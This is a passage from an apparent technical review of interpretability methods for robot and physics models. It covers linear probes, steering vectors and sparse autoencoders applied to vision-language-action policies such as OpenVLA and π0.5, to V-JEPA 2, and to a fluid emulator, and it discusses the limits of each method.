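Because the inputs changed throughout each movement, the researchers tracked how the fixed points shifted over time. Nearly all small disturbances to the activity faded in the supervised networks. In the networks trained by reinforcement learning, many disturbances persisted without growing, a regime known as the edge of chaos. A steering vector added once should therefore soon lose its effect in the supervised networks but could influence the rest of the movement in the reinforcement-learning networks, even if a probe read the same variable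 equally well from both.

*Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the choice between reinforcement and supervised learning affects which attractors a recurrent network forms. But resemblance to motor cortex doesn't show that the brain learns by reinforcement, since other kinds of training might produce it too. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities* (Bu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that most model networks start from random weights and learn a single task, whereas motor cortex has built up a large repertoire of movements during development. Bu, Jiang and colleagues found that pretraining a network that controls a body made its activity more like that of motor cortex.

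### Rhythms in robot controllers

Recent studies of robot controllers often look for limit cycles, closed loops to which activity returns after a disturbance. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) found that recurrent policies settled into limit cycles that corresponded to particular patterns of behaviour. The evidence comes mainly from two-dimensional navigation tasks that restart at regular intervals, and the restarts may encourage repetition. Policies for continuous control might rely on fixed points or chaotic activity instead.

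*Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks for Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Complex Animal-Inspired Robots* (2025) compared two controllers for a walking robot modelled on a dung beetle. One was a gated recurrent network, whose activity followed a loop only after training. The other kept changing its own weights as the robot walked, and the loop appeared in those weights. When the rules for changing them were untrained, the weights drifted in one direction. A full account of the second controller has to treat the weights as part of its state, and a probe or sparse autoencoder applied only to activations would miss them.

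A network that passively follows a rhythmic input can trace a loop on a plot, so a loop alone doesn't establish a limit cycle. A better test is to push the activity off the loop and see whether it comes back, as it did in Saxena and colleagues' cycling networks. Similarly, rotating activity doesn't establish that recurrent connections produce the rotation. Almani and colleagues report rotational dynamics in the controllers of simulated rodents, but activity in Kalidindi and colleagues' networks rotated even without recurrent connections.

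Features are still useful for describing such controllers. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) studies a model that predicts how four-legged robots with different bodies will move. Its recurrent state forms a separate cluster for each body, and forward speed varies smoothly within each cluster. A second part of the state loses information about the body but keeps the speed gradient. A speed probe fitted to this second part on one robot might therefore transfer more easily to another, although a smooth gradient on a plot doesn't guarantee that the direction representing speed is the same for every body.

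Some controllers have no internal dynamics to analyse. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) studies HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Policies for such tasks are typically layered networks that convert the current observation into an action, with no memory of earlier steps. The paper still finds distinct phases in the movement, and argues that looking at inputs and outputs one moment at a time can't explain the movement. In a network without memory, the phases must come from the loop between the network and the body. Fixed-point analysis would therefore have to include the positions and velocities of the runner's limbs in the state $x$, and the physics of the body in the rule $F$.

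## Does a direction that can be read also control the movement?

Large robot policies and video models have too many parameters for the complete analysis that works on a three-bit memory. Researchers instead fit probes to their activations, then add vectors to see what changes. Four such studies seem to disagree. In two, simple edits to the activations changed what a robot did, and in another, a single vector changed a fluid simulation. In the fourth, it took dozens of directions to change how a video model represents the path of a ball.

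### What probes recover from robot policies

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, fitted linear probes to all 33 hidden layers of OpenVLA as it moved bowls onto plates in simulation. The probes predicted yes-or-no facts, such as whether a bowl was on the plate or in the robot's grasp, with more than 90% accuracy at most layers. But many of these facts are nearly always false, which makes high accuracy easier to achieve. Lu and colleagues dropped facts that were true in fewer than 1% of frames, but a probe that always answers "no" is still 95% accurate on a fact that is true in 5% of them.

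Buurmeijer and colleagues probed continuous variables in four policies: OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5. They averaged the activations over all tokens in the language model part of each policy and fitted a probe at each layer. The probe at the best layer predicted the position of the robot's hand with an $R^2$ between 0.81 and 1.00, depending on the policy, the dataset and the coordinate. For the hand's orientation, the $R^2$ was between 0.53 and 0.99.

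Scores for the robot's next commands were much lower. They were also about a third lower on recordings of real robots than on simulated data, while scores for position hardly changed. Buurmeijer and colleagues suggest that policies trained on scripted simulations learn a more rigid link between state and action. They also point out that human operators give noisier commands, which limits how well any probe can score.

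### Measurements that the policy already has

A probe's high score on the robot's state may be weak evidence of what a policy has learned. According to *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026), almost all recent policies receive the robot's measured state, such as its joint angles, as an input. Suppose a policy turns a measurement $s$ into a token $s\,e$, where $e$ is a fixed vector. The average over $N$ tokens then contains $s\,e/N$. If the other tokens don't vary along $e$, a probe with weights $N e/\lVert e \rVert^2$ recovers $s$ exactly, up to an added constant, before the policy has computed anything.

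How to interpret a probe on the language model depends on where the measurements enter the policy. Some policies write them into the text prompt, and others send them directly to the action network. In the second case, the probe can't simply be recovering them from the language model's input, unless the language model also receives information from the action network.

In the study by Buurmeijer and colleagues, OpenVLA shows most clearly that a policy can make the hand's position linearly readable from an image alone. It receives one camera image and no measurements, and its position scores were also at least 0.81. For the other policies, a fair test would compare each probe with a second probe fitted to the policy's inputs.

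Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, compared probes on the activations of OpenVLA's later layers with probes on the embedding of the current scene, which is the form in which the image enters the language model. Both sets of probes predicted how that embedding would change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. They argue that finding the current scene in the activations would be trivial, because the model receives an image of it. The probes on later layers did better at every interval.

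Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA has an internal world model. Their result shows that its layers add something to the input, but this could be only the planned action. If the robot is about to move left, the next image will probably show its arm further left, and a probe that finds the plan can predict that change even if the policy doesn't represent the consequences of its actions.

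### Accurate probes that barely respond

A probe can also estimate one variable from another that usually changes with it. When a robot opens a drawer, the drawer and the hand move together, so a probe could estimate the drawer's position from the arm's pose alone. It would be accurate until someone moved the drawer without moving the arm.

Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts*, ran this test in simulation. They fitted linear probes to OpenVLA and a smaller policy, SmolVLA, using ordinary recordings of a robot opening a drawer or turning a tap. They then set the drawer or tap to six positions while holding the robot still, and repeated this for four robot poses. Their measure of responsiveness is the gain,

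$$g = \frac{\hat{q}_{\text{end}} - \hat{q}_{\text{start}}}{q_{\text{end}} - q_{\text{start}}},$$

where $q$ is the true position and $\hat{q}$ is the probe's estimate. A faithful probe has a gain of 1, and a probe that ignores the object has a gain of 0.

| Policy and object | Error on ordinary recordings | Error when only the object moves | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, drawer | 5.6 mm | 74 mm | 0.18 |
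| OpenVLA, drawer | 3.9 mm | 76 mm | 0.15 |
| SmolVLA, tap | 0.08 rad | 0.67 rad | 0.02 |
| OpenVLA, tap | 0.06 rad | 0.65 rad | 0.05 |

When the drawer moved 100 millimetres, the probes' estimate from SmolVLA moved only 18 millimetres. The probes were therefore relying mostly on cues other than the drawer. Georgopoulos and colleagues had a similar problem when they studied motor cortex, because the movement and the force had nearly the same direction.

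These gains don't show that the policies lack the information. When Kim and colleagues replaced 36 of the ordinary training images with images in which the object and the arm varied separately, the probes became more responsive, though they did worse on ordinary recordings. The pattern didn't appear for a mug that could be anywhere on the table, because the mug's probe was already off by 128 millimetres on ordinary recordings.

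A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how well the policy will perform. In an experiment with SmolVLA, starting the robot in a different pose lowered the probe's average error from 39 to 31 millimetres, but successful attempts fell from 106 to 52 out of 128. The policy may still use the information the probe decodes, because the new pose also required different movements, which could explain the drop in success.

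### Steering through units that favour certain words

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered two policies without fitting probes. They worked with the feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

$$\text{output} = \sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i,$$

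where $f_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_i$ is its output vector. The final step of the language model can convert any of these vectors into scores for words, so the researchers could look up which words each unit favours. One unit in π0-FAST, for example, favoured "slow", "slowest" and "calm".

They then chose a group of units $S$ and fixed their activations at a value $\alpha$, which changes the output by

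$$\sum_{i \in S} \bigl(\alpha - f_i(x)\bigr)\,w_i.$$

The change depends on the input because the units' normal activations depend on it. The method needs no recordings of movement, whereas training a sparse autoencoder takes more data than robotics researchers usually have.

Researchers tested OpenVLA in simulation on ten long tasks, with ten attempts at each task for every setting. Activating "fast" units moved the robot's hand 28% further on average than activating "slow" units. This comparison doesn't show whether the "fast" units made the robot faster or the "slow" units made it slower. Activating units related to "up" in only the later half of the model's layers moved the hand almost as far as activating them in all layers, but activating them in only the earlier half had almost no effect.

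A test on a real robot arm helps separate the two effects. Häon and colleagues fine-tuned π0-FAST on demonstrations that varied in height or speed, without labelling the variations. The "low" units lowered the hand's path, and the "slow" units shortened the predicted movements. The "high" and "fast" units had little effect. The researchers suggest this may be because the policy already treats its usual movements as high and fast. Random groups of units also had little effect, so the choice of units mattered.

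The height test measured what the robot did in ten attempts per condition. In the speed test, the robot carried out only the unmodified policy's actions, while the researchers recorded what each steered version would have done from the same observations. The speed result is therefore evidence about the next command but not about a whole movement in closed loop.

### A controller built from a probe

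Buurmeijer and colleagues fit their steering directions to behaviour and calculate how much to add each time the policy runs. When the probe's estimate $\hat{y}$ exceeds the maximum $y_{\max}$, their controller adds $u = (y_{\max} - \hat{y})\,w/\lVert w \rVert^2$. It handles a minimum the same way, and adds nothing while the estimate is between the two limits.

Adding $u$ changes the estimate by $w \cdot u$. Any part of $u$ perpendicular to $w$ would make $u$ longer without changing the estimate, so the shortest vector that produces a given change lies along $w$. For example, let $w = (3, 4)$, with an estimate of 12 and an upper limit of 10. The controller adds $-2 \times (3, 4)/25 = (-0.24, -0.32)$, and the estimate falls by $0.72 + 1.28 = 2$. Because the probe reads an average over tokens, the controller adds the same vector to every token.

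A fixed steering vector shifts every estimate by the same amount, which can leave some outside the limits. The controller avoids this by shifting an estimate more when it is further from the limit. The researchers tested the effect on movement separately.

In π0 and π0-FAST, adding more of a probe's direction generally produced a larger average change in the matching command. This held for all six continuous commands, although the effect was weaker in later layers. The researchers then ran π0.5 in closed loop. They used unmodified attempts to fit probes for predicting, for example, which part of a mug the robot would grasp.

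| Preferred behaviour | Unmodified policy | Changed prompt | Method of Häon and colleagues | Probe-based controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base (simulation) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana for a blender, not a fork | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl for an oven, not a plastic one | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

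The simulated test used 100 attempts per method, and each real-robot test used 50. In the mug test, every method picked up the mug on every attempt, so the controller changed the type of grasp without causing any failed pickups. The mug's probe had little to learn from, since only seven of the 50 unmodified attempts used the handle.

These tests are the strongest evidence in the four studies that a readable direction can control movement, because they measured what the robot did. But three of the four tests were on a single robot, and all four concern a choice between two options. They don't show that a direction can set a continuous variable to a desired value.

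Another experiment comes closer to that. While carrying an object, the robot had to keep to one of two height limits, lifting it either by less than 10 centimetres or by more than 20. The controller greatly increased how often the robot kept to the limit, and the robot still usually completed its task. Picking the best of 100 candidate movements met each limit in fewer than 10% of attempts, so the controller was generating movements that the unmodified policy rarely produced. Häon and colleagues' method met the 10-centimetre limit about 74% of the time but never met the 20-centimetre one, which matches their own finding that "low" worked and "high" did not. Restricting the robot's commands also worked well, so a practical system might not need steering for a limit like this.

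### Estimates and plans

In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) found a direction in π0.5 that tracked the fraction of a task's time remaining but did not steer the policy. A linear probe recovered this fraction from the first layer of the language model with an $R^2$ of 0.95.

On new episodes of one task, this kind of probe scored 0.81 when fitted to the policy's activations and below −2,600 when fitted to the raw observations. This shows that progress is easier to read from the policy's representation. The size of the gap is less informative, because a score that low means theguesses from raw observations were far outside the possible range. A probe on raw observations with stronger limits on its weights might have done much better.

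Bhardwaj and colleagues tried to steer the policy by shifting the first layer's estimate of progress forward by 20% of the task. Probes on the later layers showed no change, and the robot's commands did not become more like those from later in the task.

The added vector $u$ stays in the residual stream unless other layers cancel it, but it changes the output of a later probe with weights $w'$ only by $w' \cdot u$. That change is zero if the later layers represent progress along a direction perpendicular to $u$, so the later probes don't prove that $u$ disappeared. The unchanged commands are better evidence that steering failed, but Bhardwaj and colleagues tested only one direction, at one layer and one strength.

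This result differs from that of the mug experiment, which used the same type of policy, perhaps because the probes read different things. The mug probe predicted what the robot was going to do. Progress describes the present situation, which the camera image still shows accurately after the vector is added.

A simple controller shows how changing an estimate of the present can even backfire. Suppose a robot raises its hand to a target height $z^*$ by sending the command

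$$\text{velocity} = k\,(z^* - \hat{z}),$$

where $\hat{z}$ is its estimate of the current height and $k$ is positive. Now add 5 centimetres to the estimate at every step. The hand stops when $\hat{z} = z^*$, which leaves it 5 centimetres too low. A probe would correctly identify the direction for height, but pushing the activity "up" along it lowers the hand. Adding 5 centimetres to the target instead would raise it. Jeong and colleagues make a related point: a fixed direction may be enough to read a quantity's current value, but a decision often depends on how the robot's actions will change it.

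When Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the fruit named in the policy's instruction, their original probe hardly responded. They trained a second probe to respond to such changes, which lowered $R^2$ to 0.33. But the policy itself ignored the new word in all ten attempts at the fruit task and reached for the original fruit, so the more sensitive probe may be reading information that this policy doesn't act on.

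A direction that can't be used to steer movement may still be useful for monitoring it. Bhardwaj and colleagues used their original type of probe to detect when a robot had stopped making progress. The probe recognised failures caused by blurred, noisy or partly hidden images, even though it hadn't been trained on any such examples.

### Motion direction in video models

Joseph and colleagues studied how V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 represent a moving ball. Their 392 synthetic clips combined eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions. Speed was readable from the earliest layers, but direction became clearly readable only about a third of the way through the network. Around that depth, many units in V-JEPA 2 had smooth cosine tuning, and their preferred directions covered the full circle, much like those of neurons in motor cortex.

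To find out how widely the network spreads this information, Joseph and colleagues fitted a probe for the sine and cosine of the ball's direction. They then removed the probe's directions from the activations, fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated the process. They had to remove about 40 to 50 directions before the probes stopped working well, and up to 80 near the output. The count isn't exact, since another table in the paper gives 136 for one of the middle layers.

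Steering also required many directions. Changing the activations along a single probe left an average error of more than 80 degrees, while changing them along all of the probes brought the error below 0.5 degrees. However, the method solves for activations that make every probe's output match the target. The error was probably measured with the same probes, which would almost guarantee a small value.

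Joseph and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test. They built the steering directions from 240 clips and fitted a separate probe to 103 other clips. Steering with 20 probes lowered the average distance between the separate probe's output and the target from 82.9 to 11.9 degrees. With one to five probes, this distance stayed above 50 degrees.

This is good evidence that the intervention changed a shared representation of direction. But the experiment still measured success with a probe, so it doesn't show that the model uses the steered activity to predict motion. V-JEPA 2 has a second network that predicts hidden or future parts of a clip, and the experiment did not test whether that network would predict a ball moving in the new direction.

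### What a large number of directions means

Removing the coordinates that the first probe found did not remove the information about the direction of motion. This counts against the network storing that direction in a few reserved coordinates, as a physics simulator would. The directions in activation space that distinguish physically possible videos from impossible ones also overlapped with those for motion no more than random directions would. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the network has separate representations for different tasks instead of one set of reusable physical variables.

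The result is consistent with linear readout, because a single probe for sine and cosine already had an $R^2$ of 0.97. Later probes therefore add almost nothing to what a researcher can read, and show only that the same information is also available elsewhere.

Even as a measure of how widely a variable is spread, the count can mislead. Suppose two units have the activations

$$h_1 = v + n, \qquad h_2 = n,$$

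where $v$ is the variable of interest and $n$ is unrelated activity with the same variance. The best probe is $h_1 - h_2$, which equals $v$ exactly. After we remove its direction, a new probe can still use $h_1 + h_2 = v + 2n$, with an $R^2$ of $1/(1 + 4) = 0.2$. The procedure finds two directions, although a change in $v$ only ever moves the activity along the first unit's axis. If we remove that axis instead, nothing about $v$ remains.

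Likewise, a linear probe for the ball's direction works only if the activations covary with the sine or cosine of that direction, and this covariance defines at most two directions in activation space. Removing both would leave a linear probe unable to recover the ball's direction, at least in the clips used to calculate the two directions. The 40 to 50 directions therefore reflect both how the probes separate motion from other activity and how the network stores motion.

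The example also shows why steering along one probe can have less effect than intended. The shortest vector that raises the probe's reading by 1 is $(0.5, -0.5)$, but a real increase of 1 in $v$ changes the activity by $(1, 0)$. A later layer that reads only the first unit would receive half that change. Subtracting the average activity at one value of $v$ from the average at another avoids this problem, because $n$ cancels out.

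### Steering a physics emulator

Fear used this kind of subtraction to find a direction for vortices in the emulator Walrus. Fear ran Walrus on 18 simulations labelled as having vortices and 10 labelled as smooth. All 28 showed two layers of fluid sliding past each other. The vector was the difference between the two groups' average activations in the last layer before Walrus converts activations into a predicted flow. Fear added this vector to the activations at every position and time step, then rescaled them to their original size.

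Subtracting the vector gradually removed two vortices from one simulation, and adding it created vortices in a smooth flow. A vector for diffusion blurred or sharpened the boundary between the fluids. Fear made a vector for speed by comparing identical simulations sampled at different time intervals. Adding this vector made a vortex form earlier, and subtracting it delayed the vortex.

The main vortex tests don't show that the vector works on new simulations, because both test simulations are also in the lists that Fear used to make the vector. The appendix lists each of them in the opposite group from the main text, which leaves some doubt about how Fear formed the groups.

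Better evidence comes from applying the vectors to different physical systems. The vortex vector increased rotation in a simulation of colliding gases, and the speed vector made shock waves in these gases travel faster. In a simulated chemical reaction, which has no fluid vortices, the vortex vector turned moving spots into spirals.

Calling these single directions is only partly accurate. The full vortex vector has separate values for each position in the flow, so it can contain the average shape and location of a vortex. Reversing its sign inverted the pressure field when it should have flattened it. In a fluid heated from below, convection increased with either sign. These results would make sense if the vector partly added a fixed picture of a vortex to the output, since subtracting that picture would produce a vortex with reversed pressures.

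Fear also averaged the vector over all positions, which removes its spatial pattern and leaves a single direction. The effects were weaker but more consistent, with one sign increasing vortices and the other reducing them. This result is better evidence for a linear feature than the result from the unaveraged vector.

In every case, Fear judged success by looking at the predicted flows. This checks the model's output rather than a probe's reading, but it can't show how closely the effect follows the size of the vector, and it doesn't establish whether the steered flows obey the laws of physics. When a flow was far from forming a vortex on its own, forcing one distorted the velocity and pressure fields.

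### Why the results differ

| Study | Source of the steering vector | Variable | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Häon and colleagues | Units that favour certain words | Speed and height | Robot's path; predicted commands for speed on the real robot |
| Buurmeijer and colleagues | Probes fitted to behaviour | Lift, grasp and choice of object | What the robot did |
| Joseph and colleagues | A series of probes | Direction of motion | A probe's reading |
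| Fear | Difference between two averages | Vortices, diffusion and speed | Appearance of the predicted flow |

One possible explanation is that direction of motion is circular and the other variables are not. No fixed vector can turn every motion by the same angle, whereas "more diffusion" or "lower" can correspond to the same vector everywhere. But this can't explain all of the difference, because Joseph and colleagues found no ring for speed, yet still needed roughly 16 to 31 directions to exhaust the information about speed. They didn't try to steer speed. If a single direction in V-JEPA 2 controlled it, this explanation would be more convincing.

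The combination of redundancy and the choice of vector probably matters more. The difference in average activity between two conditions includes every linear change that distinguishes them, however many probes it would take to find them all, while a probe's vector includes only what is useful for reading the variable. Joseph and colleagues could test this by subtracting the average activity for a ball moving right from the average for one moving up, then adding the result to the network's activity on clips of balls moving right. If that one vector turned the ball as well as 20 probes did, steering the network would not require dozens of separate adjustments.

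Joseph and colleagues suggest that the training data and objective could explain the contrast with Walrus. Walrus receives physical quantities such as pressure and predicts their next values, while V-JEPA 2 infers motion from pixels and predicts its own internal representations. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also used different layers, vectors and measures, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of training.

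Much of the apparent disagreement may come from how success is measured. An error of 50 degrees is a failure if the aim is a precise angle, but a ball that turned 40 degrees towards its target would look like successful steering to someone watching a video. Fear's vortices might look less impressive if the test required a particular strength of rotation. Timing also matters because, in the rotation example, a push has the opposite effect a quarter of a second later. Even a precise measurement of the next output can therefore give the wrong impression of what a vector does to a movement.

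## Do sparse dictionaries find features of movement with one meaning?

A sparse autoencoder could find movement variables that nobody thought to look for, but it assumes that only a few features are active at any moment. Whether that assumption holds for movement depends on what the network stores.

### When overlapping directions pay off

Suppose a layer with $d$ dimensions stores its features along random directions of length 1. The overlap between two such directions has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$ and can be positive or negative. Measuring along the direction of feature $j$ gives

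$$\phi_j \cdot h = \alpha_j + \sum_{i \neq j} \alpha_i\,(\phi_i \cdot \phi_j).$$

If $k$ other features are active at strength 1, their overlaps partly cancel, and the error has a typical size of $\sqrt{k/d}$. In a layer with 1,024 dimensions, the width of π0.5's action network, the error is about 0.1 with 10 active features, 0.3 with 100 and 1 with 1,000.

An error of 0.1 does little harm to an on-off feature, because the network can treat any reading below 0.5 as "off". With 1,000 active features, the error is as large as the signal. Training can find better arrangements than random directions, so the formula is only a rough guide.

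A threshold can't remove interference from a joint angle, because a joint angle has no "off" value, so any interference adds error to the estimate. An arm also has only a handful of joint angles, so a network has little need to store them in a way that causes interference.

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested the effect of sparsity on a small network that compressed its inputs into 20 dimensions and then reconstructed them. With 40 features that were always present, Bal measured no superposition. When each feature was absent 30% of the time, 74% of them shared dimensions, and when each was absent 80% of the time, none had a dimension to itself. With only 20 features, the trained network kept them all separate, however often they were absent.

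The result for features that are always present can't mean that each feature has its own dimension, because there are 40 features and only 20 dimensions. Bal's measure can score a dropped feature the same as one with its own dimension. The network must therefore have given some features their own dimensions and dropped the others.

This suggests that a sparse dictionary may recover a robot policy's features for grasps, objects, goals and skills. Each of these is present only some of the time, so the policy can benefit from storing many of them along overlapping directions. The dictionary should do worse on joint angles, hand position and speed, which are always present.

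### What dictionaries find in robot policies

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained dictionaries on π0.5 and OpenVLA. They averaged each layer's activations over all tokens to get one vector per time step. They inspected 20 random features from each of six dictionaries and judged 95 of the 120 to be interpretable, meaning the feature's activity consistently coincided with a recognisable event or scene.

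A feature that responds to a single scene can pass this test, so Swann and colleagues also checked how general the features were, and found a few that were very general. In almost every episode of LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, one feature became active when the robot's hand was above an object it was about to grasp, and another was active while the robot carried the object. Both events come and go, as the prediction requires.

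To sort the remaining features, they labelled 15 features as general and 15 as memorised, and fitted a classifier to these examples. For LIBERO, it estimates the probability that a feature is general as

$$P = \sigma(-4.20 + 1.89\,o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,a - 0.36\,\ell),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The other letters describe the feature's activity: how often it switches on per episode ($o$), the share of episodes in which it appears ($c$), its average peak ($a$), and the share of an episode for which it stays on each time ($\ell$). The classifier labelled 98% of the features in one layer of π0.5 as memorised.

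That figure is probably too high. For a feature that switches on briefly, exactly once in every episode, the first three terms add up to −0.51. This gives it about a 38% probability of being general, so the classifier calls it memorised unless its peak is unusually high. Swann and colleagues report a feature that appeared near the start of 73% of episodes but still counted as memorised, and they acknowledge that the method probably misses general features.

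The share in the same layer was 95% in a version of π0.5 trained on DROID, a much more varied collection of recordings from real robots. Swann and colleagues conclude that varied training data produces more general features. This is plausible, but they fitted a separate classifier for each dataset, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable.

They steered π0.5 with the two general features described above, on three tasks each. Adding the first feature's direction made the robot hover over the object without picking it up. Adding the second's made it skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. Since the destination was a plate in two tasks and a basket in the third, the second direction can't simply encode one fixed location. But many other features with equally clear meanings had little effect or an unpredictable one, so a clear meaning doesn't reliably predict what a feature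 will do.

These dictionaries were too small to show whether the policies use superposition. The π0.5 dictionaries had as many entries as the layer had dimensions, and the OpenVLA dictionaries had half as many. When Swann and colleagues tried larger dictionaries, many more of the entries were dead.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with larger dictionaries. Its dictionaries for OpenVLA had 32,768 entries, eight for each of a layer's 4,096 dimensions. In the first layer, 94% of the entries were in use, but in the last layer only 8% were, or about 2,600, which is fewer than the layer has dimensions. The later layers may not need superposition, or the ten tasks each dictionary was trained on may not contain enough variety to keep more entries in use.

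### Accurate reconstructions that stop the robot

A dictionary can reconstruct a layer's activations almost perfectly and still lose information the policy needs to complete its tasks. Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction while the policy was running. In one middle layer, the reconstruction explained 99.9% of the variance, but the robot failed every task. Even in the last layer, its success rate fell from 68% to 35%.

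OpenVLA chooses each part of a command from 256 bins, so a small error can select the wrong bin. In the failed attempts, the commands typically shrank to almost nothing. The arm then stood still, so the camera image stayed the same and the policy repeated the same commands. π0.5 produces continuous commands and succeeded at least 95% of the time with a reconstruction in any of the layers tested.

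Grant and colleagues found another way a good reconstruction can fail. π0.5 plans 50 actions at once and uses a separate token for each. Reconstructing each token in the action network separately lowered the success rate from 89.9% to 81.3%. Reconstructing the average of the 50 tokens and copying it to every position lowered the rate to 3.3%, although the reconstruction had an $R^2$ above 0.95.

For example, suppose half the tokens are for approaching an object, with activations (10, 1), and half are for grasping it, with activations (10, −1). Their average, (10, 0), differs from each token by only about a tenth of the token's length, but it no longer distinguishes approaching from grasping, so the information about when to close the hand is lost.

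The effect of averaging varied between policies.

| Policy | No dictionary | Each token separately | Average of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |

Much of the damage probably comes from replacing the original activations with the average, which removes the differences between tokens. In a smaller test, Grant and colleagues kept those differences by adding the dictionary's change to the original activations. Success with averaging rose from 0% to 73% in OpenVLA-OFT, from 2% to 82% in GR00T N1.5 and from 3% to 100% in X-VLA. They did not try this on π0.5. Steering also adds a vector to the original activations, so the collapse is not a reason to dismiss Swann and colleagues' averaged dictionaries.

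Grant and colleagues also varied how many entries could be active for each token in π0.5's action network. With 32 active entries, the robot succeeded in 109 of 240 attempts. With 128, it succeeded in 205, or 85%, about the same rate as the unmodified policy. Describing one planned action faithfully therefore seems to take many active entries. By the formula above, 128 features active at equal strength in 1,024 dimensions would interfere with each other by about 0.35. The number of entries a dictionary needs may differ from the number of features the network uses, because a dictionary may need several entries for one variable.

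### Objects that never change places

A dictionary can also combine two features into one. In a typical set of robot demonstrations, each object starts in nearly the same place every time. Suppose the network represents an object and its location along two perpendicular directions of length 1, and both have strength 1 whenever the object is present. Two separate entries would need coefficients that add up to 2. A single entry halfway between the two directions can represent the same activity with a coefficient of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Training favours the single entry because it either penalises large coefficients or limits how many entries can be active.

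A sparse dictionary can combine an object and its location into one entry even if the network represents them separately. Steering with that entry changes both, so it can't show whether the robot is looking for a soup can or moving to the spot where the can used to be. Recordings with the object in many places would remove the correlation between object and location.

Even then, a layer may not have one correct dictionary. In a network that controls a two-wheeled robot, one part might use the speeds of the left and right wheels, $L$ and $R$, while another uses the forward speed, $(L+R)/2$, and the turning rate, which is proportional to $R-L$. All four variables are linear readouts of the same two-dimensional activity, so a sum that included all four at full strength would count the activity twice. If the robot mostly drives straight, a sparse autoencoder will favour forward speed and turning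 rate, because the turning rate is usually zero. The wheel speeds would then be missing from the dictionary even though the network uses them.

Grant and colleagues tested whether π0.5 ties movements to objects or to locations. They recorded the action network's activations during one task and inserted them while the robot faced a different scene with a different instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, π0.5's commands were closer to those of the recorded task. Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy stores a movement as a path through fixed positions on the table, not as an action on an object.

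The transplant is weak evidence for this conclusion. Grant and colleagues replaced all the activations for the planned actions in the last two of the action network's 18 layers. In π0.5's flow-matching formula, the commands are the starting noise plus shifts calculated from the last layer. If every shift comes from a recording, the robot will repeat the recorded movement whatever the camera shows. Grant and colleagues confirmed that also using the recorded noise reproduces the recorded action exactly. Any policy with this design would do the same, including one that locates the object anew in every image.

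The lower figure for SmolVLA, 52.1%, may also partly reflect the method. For SmolVLA, the researchers replaced only the output of each layer's feed-forward part and let the rest of the policy's activity pass through unchanged.

A test on a real arm has the same problem. Grant and colleagues moved an object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. With the transplanted activations, the arm reached for the old position in all 50 trials. Without them, the same policy moved the arm to the object's new position, which counts against the idea that the policy had only learned fixed positions.

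Other evidence that the policy relies on fixed positions is stronger. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which moving the objects cut π0.5's success rate from 92–98% to 8–38%. They also found that naming a different object in the instruction did not significantly change where the hand ended up. The policy may therefore depend heavily on familiar positions in some settings and follow the object in others.

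### Removing and amplifying single features

If a feature of movement has one meaning, removing it should disturb only one part of the behaviour. Jin and colleagues tested this by setting one dictionary coefficient at a time to zero. To choose which features to test, they first found key moments in the path of the robot's hand. They reduced each path to the fewest points that straight lines could connect while staying close to the original, and grouped similar points into events such as grasping or releasing. They then ranked features by how sharply their activity changed at these events.

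| Part of policy | No change | Top features by event | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, language model | about 97% | 94 to 96% | 95.8 to 96.3% |
| π0.5, action network | 96.4% | 0 to 15% | 73 to 96% |

In OpenVLA, the event-based ranking found features that were more important than the most active ones, whose removal lowered success by only 4 or 5 points. In π0.5's action network, removing almost any highly ranked feature made the robot fail, whichever ranking was used.

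Such a large effect shows that a feature matters, but not what it means. Jin and colleagues also found that success fell by nearly the same amount on other tasks as on those for which they had selected a feature. The features therefore probably contribute to movements common to many tasks. A feature that every movement needs could have one meaning, such as keeping the arm steady, but success rates can't show what that meaning is.

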